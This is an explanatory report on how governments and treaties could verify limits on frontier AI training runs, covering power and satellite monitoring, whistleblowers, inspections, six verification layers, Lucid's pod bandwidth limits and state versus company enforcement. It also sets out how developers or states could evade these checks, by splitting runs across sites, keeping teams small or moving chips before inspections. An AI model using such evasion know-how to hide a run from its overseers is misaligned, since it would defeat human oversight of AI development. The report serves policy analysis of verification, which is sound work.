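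Electricity use gives similar clues. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 10,000 of them use as much as a small town. Inspectors can use unusually high consumption to decide where to go, although many industrial sites use this much power too. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has turned it into a data center.

Splitting a run weakens these checks more than any others, but the effect depends on the size of the parts. Even the smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would be conspicuous. In the four-company example, each part has slightly fewer than the 10,000 chips that agencies can probably find. Each part would also most likely be in a cloud company's publicly known data center, and a picture of the building doesn't show who is renting the chips inside.

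### Informants and inspections

Training a frontier model involves many people, any of whom could report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one of them did would be 94 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. A developer could therefore make a report much less likely by keeping the group small and loyal, and Baker and colleagues warn that this will get easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

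Splitting a run involves more people, such as technicians, suppliers and landlords at every site, but many of them know very little about it. A technician at one of the four cloud companies might know only that a customer is renting a lot of chips. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, what their employer has told inspectors. A technician who knew that the chips were training a model could then notice if the company had told inspectors they were running a chatbot. Regular meetings with inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards would encourage people to come forward.

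Like California's SB 53, EU law already protects people who report violations of its AI rules. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would go further by canceling any confidentiality agreement that prevented such a report and offering asylum to informants and their families. It doesn't require rewards, which they fear could look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

A tip is most useful if someone can check it before the evidence disappears. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours, and until then officials could watch it and search departing vehicles. Scher and colleagues modeled these provisions on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Chip Security Act is weaker because the House version lists "periodic" audits as just one option. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move chips before an expected visit.

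The treaty would allow at most 20 of these inspections per country each year. That is enough for a run at four sites but far too few for one at hundreds. However, one site could lead inspectors to others, because its machines have to exchange updates with theirs.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the think tank RAND, ask how countries could check each other's compliance with any agreement on large-scale AI. They treat thousands of chips under one organization's control as one cluster, even if they are in many places, so a split run falls under the same rules as a run in one building.

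Owners would declare their chips and what they used them for. Inspectors would have to confirm that these declarations were true, that the declared work followed the rules, that known data centers did no other large-scale work, and that nobody had a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. A violator would exploit whichever was hardest to check. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four.

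| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they did | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted chips repeat parts of the declared work | Measurements are imprecise and could require millions of sensors |
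| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Participants may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence, with or without consent | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Repeating parts of the declared work should be especially useful for detecting a split run. Suppose one of the four companies declared its quarter of the run as a complete run. Inspectors with saved copies of the model could reproduce the steps between two synchronizations, but not the sudden change at each synchronization, because that change depends on updates from the other three companies. The developer would have to explain where the change came from.

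This works only at sites that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues concede that decentralized training makes inspections for hidden clusters harder, but they expect whistleblowing and the tracking of chips from the factory to remain effective. The three technical layers would also fail if a run used thousands of consumer devices instead of AI chips, but such a run would probably involve many people, any of whom could reveal it.

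The layers that depend on people could start soonest. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it would remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress.

### Limits on the links between chips

Another approach is to make secret training impractically slow. Serving users takes much less outside communication than training a very large model, because questions and answers are mostly short text. Inspectors could therefore limit the links between groups to speeds that are fast enough for serving users but too slow for training. Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow such limits, and Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* presents a detailed design.

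Lucid divides a data center into "pods", each just large enough to run a current frontier model. In its example, a pod is a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. A busy pod would need at most about 60 megabytes per second for incoming text and images, so Lucid sets the limit at 125 megabytes (1 gigabit) per second. A router also sends each request to a random pod. This prevents a developer from dividing a model's layers among pods, because one pod couldn't reliably send its results to the pod with the next layers.

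Lucid estimates that training a model of 60 trillion parameters, ten times its estimate for the current frontier, would take at least 350 times as long under these limits. The data needed to train the model would fill the memory of at least 36 pods, so the pods would have to communicate constantly. The estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis, and Lucid has not yet built or tested the system. The slowdown also depends on the speed limit, and at 10 gigabits per second training would take only about 35 times as long.

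The design offers much less protection against smaller models. At Lucid's figure of 8 bytes per parameter, one pod could hold the training data for a model of up to about 1.7 trillion parameters. The model in the four-company example has 1 trillion, so each pod could train its own copy and synchronize with the others only occasionally. Lucid's limits are therefore better suited to enforcing an agreement against larger models than to enforcing today's compute thresholds.

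They would also burden honest developers. An AI agent could no longer search the web or run code from inside a pod, so developers would have to move those functions elsewhere. Because each request goes to a random pod, the system would have to resend the whole conversation every time. Fine-tuning and experimental work would become much harder, and permitted training would need separate facilities with other safeguards. Inspectors would need cameras and spot checks to make sure nobody had added a hidden connection.

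The limit applies to every pod, so spreading pods over more buildings wouldn't get around it. But, like most of Baker and colleagues' technical checks, it has no effect on chips that inspectors haven't found.

### A private company or a state?

A government has far more power over a company on its own territory than over another state. Scher and colleagues rated how useful various checks would be in both cases. The table shows the smallest cluster, in H100-equivalents, for which they considered each check very useful. "None" means they considered the check at best somewhat useful at any size.

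| Check | Within a country | Between states |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | 16 | 16 |
| Sales records | 1,000 | 16 |
| Inspections | 100 | 100 |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Electricity data | None | 10,000 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 | None |
| Whistleblowers | None | 16 |
| Location reports from chips | None | None |

These ratings are judgments, not test results. The rating for mandatory reporting between states seems too favorable, since a state sheltering a run could leave it out of its reports.

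A government can demand sales records from companies within its borders, question their staff and send in the police. It keeps these powers if a run is split among local suppliers, but if the run is split among countries, each government can investigate only the part on its own territory. The draft treaty tries to address this by making every country responsible for its part, even when a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

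A state that shelters a training run can falsify the register, choose loyal staff, punish informants and put the chips in military buildings that foreigners can't enter. Sales records may still expose the run, since even secret government projects have usually bought chips through traceable channels, but they will be less useful if the state makes its own chips.

Inspections depend on the cooperation of the country being inspected. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, a short-notice inspection would need the agreement of every member of a council that at first includes only the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear arms control, but a refusal would not show what was in the building.

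It may also be unclear whether a government is protecting a run or doesn't know about it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory. Governments should normally discover these before foreign inspectors do, so one that failed to report a large run would come under suspicion. Failure to report is weaker evidence against a government when the run was split into many small parts, because the government could honestly have missed it.
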